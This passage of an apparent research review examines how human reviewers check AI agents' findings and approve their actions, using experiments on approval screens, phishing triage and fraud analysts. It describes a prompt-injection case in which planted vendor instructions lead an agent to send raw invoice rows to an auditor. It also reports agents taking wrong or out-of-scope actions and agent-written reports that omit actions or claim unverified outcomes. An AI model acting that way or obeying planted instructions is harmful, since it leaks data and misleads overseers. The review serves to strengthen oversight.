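These experiments used short tasks with little at stake. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment spent about a minute on each question. An accounts manager may catch errors that a crowd worker would miss, because she knows her suppliers, can phone someone, and may have to justify her decision later. But she is also likely to be reviewing her hundredth finding of the month, which a half-hour experiment can't reproduce. Blanchard and colleagues found few direct studies of AI advice that organisations give in real settings.

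Wrong answers were also common. They made up half the cases in two experiments, about 40% of the doubtful sentences in the DeepMind study and a quarter of the meals. Those shares may be realistic for fraud alerts, but they are much higher than a reviewer would see from an agent that is rarely wrong.

An experiment on court records more closely resembles risk work. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant for checking debt-collection cases in Los Angeles in which the defendant never responded. Case files average about 55 pages. The assistant gives a recommendation on whether the file meets each of seven legal requirements and highlights the supporting passages in the original documents.

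In a controlled study with 66 law students, those who used the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement than those without it. The gains were largest where students would otherwise have had to search many documents, with up to 62% fewer errors. This fits the theory that help is most useful when it makes checking easier.

The students improved even though they saw recommendations as well as evidence. This doesn't contradict the DeepMind study, because Worledge and colleagues compared the assistant with no assistant, so quotes without recommendations might have worked better or worse. The students also had more time to check the highlighted passages than the court's own attorneys, who spend about four minutes on a case.

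Company records also differ from public facts in that a reviewer may be unable to look them up. A crowd worker in the DeepMind experiment who distrusted the AI's quotes could search the web for better ones. Kim and colleagues gave people links to real, relevant and generally accurate pages, so anyone who opened them had a fair chance of finding the answer. The accounts-payable manager may have no access to the bank statement. Showing her only the evidence would protect her from a bad argument, but she would still lack that record. None of these experiments tested whether people notice that the decisive record is missing, or whether a line listing the sources the agent did not search would prompt them to ask for it.

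## Experiments on approving an action: what the approval screen shows

A reviewer who accepts a finding still has to decide whether to approve the proposed action. The action may target the wrong record, or it may break a restriction in a way that is visible only in the agent's earlier steps.

### Correct findings, wrong actions

Agents often diagnose a problem correctly and then take the wrong action. In *SREGym* (2026), a test in which agents diagnose and repair faults in cloud software, repairs succeeded in 68% to 89% of correctly diagnosed cases, depending on the agent. When the first diagnosis was wrong, repairs still succeeded in 22% to 62% of cases, because the agents kept observing and adjusting the system. A successful action therefore doesn't prove that the finding was true.

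*OpenSec* (2026) tested security agents on simulated attacks. GPT-5.2 identified the real threat, but in 82.5% of its 40 runs it also took at least one wrong containment action (a step such as cutting a machine off from the network). It fetched trusted evidence about the target before only 37.5% of its containment actions. The best current models are well ahead of GPT-5.2 and may show more restraint.

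A simulated case in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) shows how such an error can go uncorrected even when an agent notices it. One agent correctly identified vpn-gw-2 as the compromised machine and objected when the agent in charge isolated vpn-gw-1, but the agent in charge did not change the target. The objecting agent's final record still listed vpn-gw-1 as the contained machine, although its written account named vpn-gw-2. A reviewer would have had to compare the two to see that the compromised machine might still be connected.

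*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) collected 199 incidents involving agents and classed 25 as actions on the wrong environment, path, recipient or amount. Of the 199, 72 caused real harm, and most of the others were attacks staged by researchers or tests by vendors, so 25 in 199 is not an estimate of how often agents pick the wrong target.

The accounts-payable manager could easily miss an error like this. Suppose the company also buys from a firm called Harlow Print. The agent correctly finds the double payment to Harlow Packaging but proposes to hold Harlow Print's next invoice. If she spends six minutes on the duplicate payment and a few seconds on the proposed action, she may well approve holding the wrong supplier's invoice.

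*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends keeping separate records of the diagnosis, the proposed change, the authorised execution and the verified recovery, because a command can finish without fixing anything. For a payment hold, the last step would be to check that the right invoice, and no other, is on hold.

The approval should also cover one exact action. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) explain in *Approve What, Exactly?* that European payment rules link the code a payer enters to the payee and amount on the screen, so changing either makes the code invalid. If the approval step worked this way, the manager's click could only place a hold on invoice HP-2107.

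### People approve actions they could recognise as out of scope

An exact description of an action doesn't guarantee a good decision. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 US residents from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet, went beyond the assistant's tasks. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount.

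Participants who decided on every action approved the seven out-of-scope actions 40.3% of the time. Some of these approvals were probably sensible. Most participants (88%) let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked for but does little harm. Without the phone call, the rate falls to 32%. Participants also had nothing real at stake.

Another group set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. This group blocked about 40% of the out-of-scope actions, compared with about 60% for people who decided on every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. Yan recruited some of this group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison. It is still a reasonable warning to a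 finance director who sets limits for an agent, because an "ask" rule leaves the whole decision to whoever answers.

### A permitted step that completes a forbidden workflow

Sometimes a reviewer could study a proposed action closely and find nothing wrong with it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and tells it that the company's outside auditor may receive "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

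An agent asks to send a file to an auditor. The user allows the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary, but the file contains rows that the user wanted to keep inside the company. Hossain and colleagues call this a *cumulative* violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by relating the request to earlier steps. A *local* violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself.

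The same thing could happen without an attacker. The Harlow agent might propose emailing the supplier a file about the two payments. If it had made that file from the company's whole payment list, the email could disclose other suppliers' account numbers.

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. Software records what the agent does and supplies the facts on the screen, without relying on the agent's own account. The design follows four principles:

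- Repeat the user's original restriction word for word.
- Show the exact tool, file and recipient, and check again if any of them changes after the review.
- Combine the proposed action and the relevant earlier steps into one statement of their effect.
- Link each claim to the recorded events behind it, and show missing evidence as missing.

In the invoice example, the screen shows the restriction "summary totals only". Just above the buttons, it displays a statement that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that the proposed action would send it to the approved auditor. The screen does not label this a violation, so the reviewer has to compare the statement with the restriction and decide.

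### How a file inherits its lineage

To produce that statement, the software has to track where each file came from. Whenever the agent writes a new file, the file inherits the lineage of everything the agent read to make it:

L(new file) ⊇ L(input 1) ∪ L(input 2) ∪ … ∪ L(input k)

L is a file's lineage, the set of sources it descends from. ∪ combines sets, and ⊇ means "includes at least". If the agent makes report.csv from a supplier list and a table of invoice rows, the lineage of report.csv includes both. So does the lineage of any chart or PDF the agent later makes from report.csv, whatever the new file is called.

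The rule is cautious because it doesn't depend on how much of each input ended up in the new file. This keeps sensitive sources in the record, but it also means that a harmless file of totals descends from the raw rows just as report.csv does. Lineage alone therefore can't distinguish the file the user wanted from the one the user prohibited. The reviewer also needs to know what the agent did to the rows, such as whether it copied them or added them up.

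The software classes each request as allowed, a violation or unknown. It returns "unknown" when its record of the lineage is incomplete, for example because the agent used a program that the recorder doesn't cover. If it classed such requests as allowed, reviewers would think that someone had checked the file, while classing them as violations would raise many false alarms, which reviewers might learn to ignore. The security system AIDA similarly treats an empty search as a gap in the evidence. In a separate test without reviewers, the software flagged 107 of 120 requests that broke a restriction and 5 of 120 harmless ones.

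### Four approval screens compared

Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four screens and decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restriction. The requests involved email and calendars, cloud documents, or purchasing, and each came at the end of a workflow of up to 12 steps. This gave 960 decisions, 240 for each screen.

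| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool, file and recipient as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a full log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
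| The ledger, with the same facts as the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Unsafe approvals were 30.8 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the short description. Adding the evidence (the exact details, the restriction and the log) accounted for 22.5 of those points, and organising the same facts around the consequence accounted for the other 8.3.

The benefit of organising the facts is uncertain. After adjusting for the type of task, its length and the order of the requests, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may have made no difference. They didn't register their analysis in advance. The evidence that the ledger saves time is slightly better. People decided about five seconds faster with the ledger than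 with the log, and the interval runs from 0.1 to 11 seconds.

In the longest workflows, people approved 13 of 60 unsafe requests with the ledger and 20 of 60 with the log. But when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with each screen. One sentence may be too short to explain that a PDF came from a chart, which came from a spreadsheet, which came from the raw rows. Hossain and colleagues suggest adding a small lineage diagram. These groups of requests are small and overlap, so the pattern is only weak evidence.

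Legitimate approvals also fell, from 110 of 120 with the short description to 103 of 120 with the ledger. The difference of seven may be due to chance, but a real drop would matter a great deal in a company where violations are rare. If 10 of every 1,000 requests break a restriction and people behave as they did in the study, the ledger would prevent about three more unsafe actions than the short description and block about 58 more legitimate ones. The ledger would then be the better choice only if an unsafe action does more than about 19 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked one. Sending a supplier's bank details to a stranger probably does that much harm, but putting a two-day hold on the wrong invoice may not.

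People would also behave differently if nearly every request were harmless. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk. A later section covers approval fatigue in daily use.

### Errors in long records

The workflows in that study had at most 12 steps, whereas the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined typically had 59. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how people check longer records. It reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that works in a web browser and displays its plan, its actions and screenshots of the pages it visits.

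In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent at any time. Eight of the nine completed attempts to put a particular pizza in an online shopping cart succeeded. But 10 of the 12 completed attempts to work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of the three reached the correct answer. One participant in the pizza task believed an entry in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart, when the cart contained two.

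Participants found the record long and repetitive. Many looked at the final answer and read further only if it seemed odd. An estimated price doesn't look odd, so reviewers who check this way would miss it.

### Three kinds of summary

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried summaries, which they wrote by hand and showed beside answers the agent had already produced. Participants had to say whether each answer was correct, with the full record still available.

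| Summary | What it emphasised | Wrong answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's steps in order | 39% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with citations | Reasons for the answer, with a brief account of the steps | 52% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist | The requirements of the task and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 8.7 minutes |

The tasks differed between designs, so they may account for some of the difference. Participants' written explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy, because a sensible plan looks the same whether or not the agent carried out each step properly. "Search payments, compare invoices, check for refunds" would look fine to the accounts-payable manager even if the agent had looked for refunds in the wrong table.

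Some participants couldn't fit the checklist's separate items into an account of what the agent had done, and they went back to the full record more often. But the checklist did list assumptions, and one participant ranked it best because it showed what the agent couldn't find.

### More confidence without more errors found

For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that combined the checklist with the full record. Clicking on a requirement took the participant to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants, who could also search the web, each judged four answers with this display and four with the original one. Half of the answers were wrong.

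Participants judged 37 of 48 answers (77.1%) correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 (72.9%) with the old one. Based on the published averages, they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers. When participants caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 seconds with the old one.

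Participants' confidence changed more than their accuracy. With the old display, they rated their confidence at 3.6 on a seven-point scale when they accepted a wrong answer and 5.0 when they accepted a right one. With the new display, the two ratings were almost the same, at 4.8 and 4.7. Asking reviewers how sure they were and rechecking the approvals they doubted would therefore not have helped a company find the wrong ones. Each rating for wrong answers is based on only 11 acceptances, so a larger study could give a different result.

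Many participants searched the web and did the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the new display's effect on accuracy. A manager with a queue of findings to review would seldom have time for that, and some of the records she needs aren't on the web.

A clearer display makes it easier to find a particular fact. In *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), eight people answered questions about what an agent had done, such as how it had spent its time and which files it had produced. With a clearer display, they answered in 90 seconds on average instead of 145, and got 93% of the answers right instead of 80%. But the participants knew from the questions what to look for, whereas the manager doesn't know in advance that she should look for a returned payment.

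### When the summary is wrong

In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' display, a green check mark meant the agent's record showed a requirement as complete. If the record was wrong, the check mark was wrong too, and the researchers suspect the check marks contributed to the false confidence. The ledger's statements, by contrast, were always correct in the study with 80 volunteers, and people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a confidently worded but incorrect statement could cause the automation bias that the ledger is meant to reduce. They propose testing whether reviewers catch statements that are deliberately wrong or incomplete.

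A complete record contains the evidence, but people miss errors in it. A summary is quicker to read, but whoever or whatever writes it decides what the reviewer will notice. Summaries written by the agent itself are the riskiest. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a language model only an agent's closing report, it could reconstruct about a fifth of the agent's actions by type. The reports left out almost as much in sessions that went well as in sessions where the developer later changed the agent's code, so reviewers can't use missing detail to tell which sessions went badly.

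A safer summary takes its facts from the system's log and links each one to the logged event that supports it. Links help most with claims about actions, such as "searched the payment list". But about a third of the claims in the coding agents' reports were about outcomes, such as "the bug is fixed". Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any outcome claim that no logged action verified. "No refund found" would then be marked if the agent had never searched the bank records.

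A warning may help reviewers more by being visible than by the information it contains. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose code sometimes contained a defect that made the automated checks fail, and sometimes a silent defect that the checks did not catch. Participants readily noticed the failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran only general checks or misread the evidence of a defect. A hold on the wrong supplier is a silent defect, since the accounting software will place it without an error message. Software could make some of these errors visible by comparing the supplier in the finding with the supplier in the proposed action and displaying a warning if they differ.

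It may also help to involve people before the agent starts. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four ways for 48 people to supervise an agent on live websites. The strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than whether they corrected them. People using plan-based strategies encountered fewer problematic actions, but they were not correspondingly better at stopping the ones that still occurred. For the duplicate-payment search, a plan would list the tables the agent intended to read. The manager could add the bank statements before the agent wrote a finding and gave her a persuasive rationale for it.

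## Experiments with security analysts, fraud analysts and other professional reviewers

Most participants in the experiments so far were crowd workers, students or volunteers. Few researchers have tested people who review cases for a living, partly because professionals are hard to recruit.

### Microsoft's trial of its phishing agent

Phishing emails are meant to trick people into revealing a password or opening a harmful file. Many employers ask staff to report suspicious emails, and analysts then sort the reported emails, most of which are harmless. Microsoft sells an agent that judges whether each reported email is malicious and writes a short rationale. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested the agent with 167 security analysts from outside the company.

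Each analyst classified 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported, of which five were malicious. For every email, the analyst could open a folder with screenshots, the full text and a list of links. Pay depended on both speed and accuracy. Bono assigned the analysts to three groups at random:

- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI.
- The "aware" group (56) saw the agent's verdict beside each email and could open its rationale. Emails that the agent had judged malicious came first.
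- The "blind" group (59) saw the emails in the same order as the aware group, but without verdicts, rationales or any mention of AI.

The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono planted some. Each queue contained one harmless email that the agent had supposedly judged malicious and one malicious email that it had supposedly judged harmless. The false verdicts came with plausible rationales. For example, an email impersonating Microsoft 365 came with the rationale for a harmless, genuine Microsoft 365 email. Bono told the aware group in the instructions that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right, which was true of their queues.

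| Email | Control group called it malicious | Aware group called it malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, and the agent said so | 82% | 88% |
| Harmless, but the agent said malicious (planted) | 48% | 54% |
| Harmless, and the agent said so | 35% | 14% |
| Malicious, but the agent said harmless (planted) | 83% | 54% |

Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the threats that the agent had called harmless, while the control group missed 17%. They accepted the planted false alarms about as often as the control group (54% against 48%).

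A "not malicious" verdict made analysts less likely to call an email malicious, by 21 percentage points when the verdict was right and by 29 points when it was wrong. So the verdicts seem to have made analysts more willing to clear any email, but no better at telling which ones to clear. This wasn't necessarily careless, since they knew 95% of these verdicts were right. The aware group also classified more emails correctly than the control group, about 83% compared with 68%. But following all the agent's verdicts would have been more accurate still, since 92% of them were right, even with the planted errors included.

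### Did the analysts rubber-stamp?

Bono concludes that the analysts were "not rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts", but this conclusion applies only to emails the agent flagged. Bono also reports that the analysts relied heavily on the agent when it cleared an email.

Even for flagged emails, the evidence is fairly weak. Each analyst saw only one planted false alarm, so the two groups are compared on only about 108 decisions. By a rough calculation, the true difference in the rate of accepting false alarms could be anywhere from 13 percentage points lower to 25 points higher, so a substantial amount of rubber-stamping could have gone undetected.

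Bono also points out that the aware group spent 53% longer on malicious emails than the control group, about 2.8 minutes each compared with 1.9. (The paper labels these figures as seconds, but they match the totals only if they are minutes.) But the aware group saw most of the malicious emails at the start, when the task was new and they may have been slower. Comparing the aware group with the blind group, which saw the emails in the same order, would separate the effect of the verdicts from that of the order, but Bono reports times and error patterns only for the aware and control groups. The order could also explain part of the difference in missed threats, if analysts noticed that malicious emails became rare after the first few.

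### Whether to hide the emails judged harmless

Microsoft's product closes the emails it judges harmless, so analysts never see them. Bono recommends this, arguing that analysts mostly agree with the agent about these emails, so having analysts review them takes time and adds little protection.

The trial's figures give reasons to doubt this. Analysts who saw the wrong verdicts still caught 54% of the planted threats, and they would have caught none if the product had hidden those emails. At the planted error rate, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts would catch about 81% of all threats if they read the whole queue and about 70% if they read only the flagged emails. The control group caught 83% of the threats the agent had supposedly cleared, which suggests that the other analysts agreed with the agent partly because they could see its verdict. A company worried about over-reliance could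 hide the verdict and still show the email.

Hiding the emails saves a great deal of time, and nearly all of the gain comes from leaving most of the queue unread. In Bono's headline result, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many threats per minute as the control group. Bono counted only the time spent on flagged emails and assumed that the agent makes no mistakes. With the planted error rate and 20% of emails malicious, the ratio was 3.1. When both groups read all 25 emails, the aware group took 50.5 minutes on average and the control group 56.9, a difference that could be due to chance.

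A company could keep much of this saving by having analysts read the flagged emails and a random sample of the cleared ones, without seeing a verdict on either. The sample would also create extra work, because someone would have to recheck the harmless emails that analysts called malicious, a mistake the control group made on 35% of ordinary harmless emails.

The planted errors may make this kind of sampling look more effective than it would be with real ones. Bono made them from emails that the agent had judged correctly, and people recognised most of the threats among them. An email that does fool the agent may also be more likely to fool a person.

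Microsoft makes the agent and ran the trial, and Bono's advice matches what the product already does. But Bono's paper includes the figures that count against this advice, which makes it much more informative than the vendors' descriptions covered earlier. An independent trial with more planted errors per analyst and a comparison of all three groups would be a better test.

The accounts-payable manager already sees only flagged payments, as Bono recommends. The trial suggests that adding unflagged payments to her queue would help less if the screen showed that the agent had found nothing wrong with them.

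### Explanations that didn't help fraud analysts

Two earlier studies tested explanations with professional fraud analysts at an online retailer that used software from Feedzai, a Portuguese fraud-detection company. A conventional statistical model gave each purchase a risk score. The system automatically approved low-risk purchases and declined high-risk ones, and analysts decided the rest.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) showed purchases from this middle band to three analysts. The analysts first saw only the data, such as the shipping address and the time since the customer's last purchase. In a second stage they also saw the score, and in a third, an explanation listing the six details that had raised or lowered the score the most. The researchers tested three methods of producing the list.

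The analysts were right 62.0% of the time with data alone, 51.0% with the score added, and between 56.5% and 59.7% with an explanation as well. The score seemed to make the analysts less accurate, and the explanations seemed to offset some of that loss. But the test was far from the analysts' normal work, because the researchers had chosen the purchases so that half were fraudulent.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the study with the same three analysts. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and Feedzai, used the real fraud rate of 15% and let analysts escalate a purchase to a senior colleague, as they could at work. They also measured mistakes in money:

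share of revenue lost = (3 × value of frauds approved + 0.8 × value of legitimate purchases declined) ÷ (4 × value of all legitimate purchases)

A missed fraud costs three times the value of the purchase, because the retailer loses the goods, pays a charge and may attract more fraud. Declining a legitimate purchase costs less, since the customer may pay with another card. Legitimate purchases count four times because the customer will probably buy again. The researchers estimated these weights from the retailer's data and conversations with the analysts.

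The researchers also added two kinds of fake explanation. One listed random details from the model's data, and the other listed details irrelevant to fraud, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. If fake explanations worked as well as real ones, any benefit would come from having an explanation on the screen and not from its content.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Decisions that were right | Average time | Escalated |
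|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79 seconds | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51 seconds | 2.2% |
| Data, score and a real explanation (three methods) | 9.7% to 11.6% | 80.9% to 83.2% | 58 to 67 seconds | 2.6% to 3.2% |
| Data, score and random details | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56 seconds | 1.2% |
| Data, score and irrelevant details | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62 seconds | 1.6% |

Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that explanations reduced losses or improved accuracy, and the real ones did no better than the fake ones. Two of the three explanation methods made analysts significantly slower than the score alone did. Yet analysts said they were sure of their decision more often with real explanations (27% to 36% of the time) than with only the score (24%). They rated the information as worse when the explanations were fake, but this did not change how well they decided.

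The score saved time more by reducing escalations than by speeding up the analysts' own work. The researchers added ten minutes for each escalation, so the drop in escalations accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved.

Accuracy was a poor guide to losses. The explanation method with the highest accuracy (83.2%) also had the highest losses (11.6%), though the difference in losses could be chance. An analyst who approved every purchase would have let every fraud through but still been right 85% of the time, more often than analysts were with any of the displays. A fraud team that chose its display by accuracy could easily choose a bad one.

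### Why the earlier study had found a benefit

Amarasinghe and colleagues give two reasons why the balanced data may have made the earlier study's results misleading. Analysts who expect little fraud may judge badly when half the purchases are fraudulent. Accuracy also means something different in a balanced sample, because a missed fraud and a wrongly declined purchase lower it equally, regardless of what each costs the retailer or how rare fraud is.

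The fraud rate can change which display gives the highest accuracy, even if analysts' error rates stay the same. In the balanced sample, analysts were most accurate with data alone. If 15% of purchases were fraudulent, the error rates from 2021 would give an accuracy of about 77% with data alone, 72% with the score, and 78% to 80% with explanations.

Explanations still beat the score alone in this calculation, so the balance of the data can't be the only reason. Chance is probably another. Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not statistically significant, although Amarasinghe and colleagues later described it as a significant increase. The gain also depended on how badly the analysts did with the score alone. At that stage, they agreed with one another no more than chance would predict on the few purchases that all three had reviewed. In 2022, the score did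 not lower accuracy, so there was no loss for the explanations to reverse.

Both studies showed the displays in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the results. With only three analysts, the later study could also have missed a modest benefit. A list of details that influenced a score is also quite different from an agent's rationale with links to invoices. The analysts asked for explanations they could easily check against other data, with everything important in one window.

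### Court files with the evidence highlighted

The assistant for reviewing debt-collection cases came closer to what those analysts wanted because it highlighted passages in the original files. It made law students faster and more accurate, as an earlier section described. Worledge and colleagues also examined what the students did when the assistant was wrong.

After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Students who had the assistant caught most of its mistakes. For each legal requirement, though, they accepted a wrong recommendation in a few cases that students without the assistant got right.

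Each group's results cover 204 case reviews with seven requirements each, or 1,428 decisions. Based on the published accuracy figures, students without the assistant made about 165 errors, and students with it made about 90. The assistant's own recommendations contained about 104 errors.

If the students caught more than half of the assistant's 104 mistakes, they accepted at most about 50. The other 40 or so of their 90 errors must have been on requirements where the assistant was right. Students may have made some of these errors because they ran out of time, since the website marked unfinished requirements as satisfied. But they probably also overruled a fair number of correct recommendations. This would explain why they caught most of the assistant's mistakes but were only slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, a difference that was not statistically significant.

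The benefit also varied with the type of problem. When the creditor had asked the court for more than its original complaint allowed, students caught the problem in 17 of 18 reviews with the assistant and 11 of 18 without it. When the case had a defect so serious that the court should have refused judgment, students caught it in 9 of 11 reviews with the assistant and 8 of 11 without it. Those numbers are too small to show whether the assistant helps with the most serious defects.

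Worledge and colleagues also checked a random sample of 92 requests for judgment and found that the court had granted all of them, although six had serious defects. The students without AI, who had a checklist and much more time than the court's attorneys, rejected about three-quarters of such cases. So a court or a company might get some of the same benefit from a checklist and a lighter workload. The team plans a year-long study in the court, which should show whether experienced staff under normal time pressure use the assistant as carefully as the students did.

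### Reports that reviewers submitted unchanged

Reviewers may check less carefully when an agent has already written the document they are supposed to produce. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) studied 71 students on a university course who were asked to find failures in a shopping chatbot, such as unsafe advice or invented product details. The paper calls the students auditors, though most had never done this kind of work.

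Each student worked for 12 minutes without AI help and 12 minutes with three agents. One agent suggested messages that might make the chatbot fail. Another read the conversation and classified any failure and its severity. A third drafted the report, which the student could edit before submitting.

The students submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports (94%) unchanged. When the classifying agent reported a failure, the student's category matched the agent's 96% of the time and the severity rating matched 81%. Reports written with the agents were longer, with a median of 52 words rather than 16. One student said of working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

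The students' high agreement with the classifying agent doesn't by itself prove over-reliance, and Park and colleagues do not report how many of the agent's mistakes the students caught. But the agent seems to have raised too many alarms. It labeled 275 of 310 exchanges as failures, whereas the researchers counted only 51 successful attempts to make the chatbot fail. Some students also complained that it flagged harmless answers. The two counts may use different definitions of failure, so the gap of 224 is not a count of false positives, but it is large enough that a careful reviewer would probably have disagreed with the agent more often.

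The agents did help the students find problems. The average student's success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and students tried a wider range of approaches. So the same tools seem to have improved the search but weakened the review. A company that measured only the number of problems found or the length of the reports would see an improvement.

For the duplicate payment, the equivalent would be an agent that writes the manager's reason for accepting the hold. The company's records would then contain a well-written justification for every approval, whether or not she had thought about it. Asking her to write one sentence herself, naming the record that convinced her, would give better evidence that she had looked.

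Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems at work. Before acting on a reported failure, they wanted to know what the audit had covered, how the students and agents had produced the finding, and whether the same attack would work again after a fix. A risk finding should include similar details about the search behind it, though four interviews can't show how common these wishes are among reviewers.

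### Auditors who give AI too little weight

Experiments in accounting have often found aversion to AI advice rather than over-reliance on it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026) cites experiments by Commerford and colleagues from 2022 and 2024 that documented this aversion. Huang, Xiao and Wang argue that neither general acceptance nor general resistance is a sensible goal, and that a check meant to reduce over-reliance could lead people to reject good advice. They also warn that people asked to judge before seeing the AI's advice may hold on to a mistaken first estimate.

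A more recent paper, *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026), describes two experiments on why experienced auditors resist AI. Both involved a client's estimate of an asset's value. Such estimates often depend on a discount rate, which converts future income into a present value. A lower rate produces a higher value, so a client that wants to look healthier may choose a rate that is too low. In the experiments, the client's rate was aggressive, meaning that it favoured the client, and a valuation specialist told the auditor so. The specialist's qualifications and conclusion were the same for every auditor, but some read that the specialist had relied heavily on AI and others that the specialist had relied on it less.

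Before the case, the auditors ranked their professional skills and wrote about either their weakest or their strongest. They tended to rank data analytics and IT among the weakest. Auditors who wrote about a weak skill gave less weight to the advice that relied heavily on AI and thought the specialist less competent, while those who wrote about a strong skill did not. In the second experiment, auditors who wrote about their commute instead gave the AI-based advice less weight than those who wrote about a strong skill.

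Peecher and colleagues conclude that auditors discount AI partly to protect their sense of competence. Moone (2026) adds in *Study*, a University of Illinois news report, that the researchers recruited the auditors through major firms in the Netherlands and had them work on paper to prevent distractions. Neither account includes effect sizes.

Auditors who discounted the specialist's advice were more likely to accept the client's aggressive estimate. Rejecting AI advice here made them less sceptical of the client, though a company might take it as a sign of healthy scepticism. Likewise, a manager who rejects a correct finding about Harlow is accepting that both payments were proper, which also needs evidence.

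The specialist's advice was always good, so the experiments can't show whether auditors who had just written about their strengths would also give more weight to bad advice. If they would, the writing exercise would make them more willing to follow AI without making them better at judging it. The advice also came from a person who had used AI, so auditors might react differently to a finding directly from an agent.

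Managers being audited may react differently from auditors. In an experiment reported by the Wisconsin School of Business, financial managers considered an auditor's recommended value for a patent. Managers whose companies used AI accepted an amount nearly 20% closer to the recommendation when the audit evidence came from an AI system than when it came from a person. Managers at companies that did not use AI trusted the AI's evidence almost as much as a person's. As with auditors, greater acceptance is an improvement only if the evidence is right.

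Auditors already had trouble weighing experts' advice before AI. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, cite research showing that auditors often fail to test the data and assumptions behind a valuation specialist's estimate, and other research suggesting that they often ignore specialists' work. A study that compares reliance on AI with perfect judgement will therefore count some mistakes as effects of AI that auditors would also make with a human adviser. Researchers can avoid this by comparing how auditors respond to the same advice from a person and from an AI system.

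To tell whether its auditors rely on an agent too much or too little, a firm would need to give them both right and wrong findings, as Bono did with phishing verdicts. It could use closed audit files whose outcomes it knows and have some auditors review them without the agent. Counting accepted wrong findings separately from rejected right ones would show which problem is more common. To study a longer-term effect, Holmstrom and Peters have proposed an experiment on whether automating one audit task with generative AI harms an auditor's judgement in the next.

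## Observations of review in working organisations

Researchers who observe a working organisation seldom know which of the agent's findings are wrong, as they usually would in an experiment, but they can see how reviewers treat real cases over weeks or months.

### An agent in a university security centre

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Two doctoral students on the research team joined the security operations centre of a large university as analysts. Over 14 months they worked regular shifts and built an agent, the Companion, to fit the centre's existing work. For the last four months they offered it to the centre's more experienced analysts, who could use it or ignore it.

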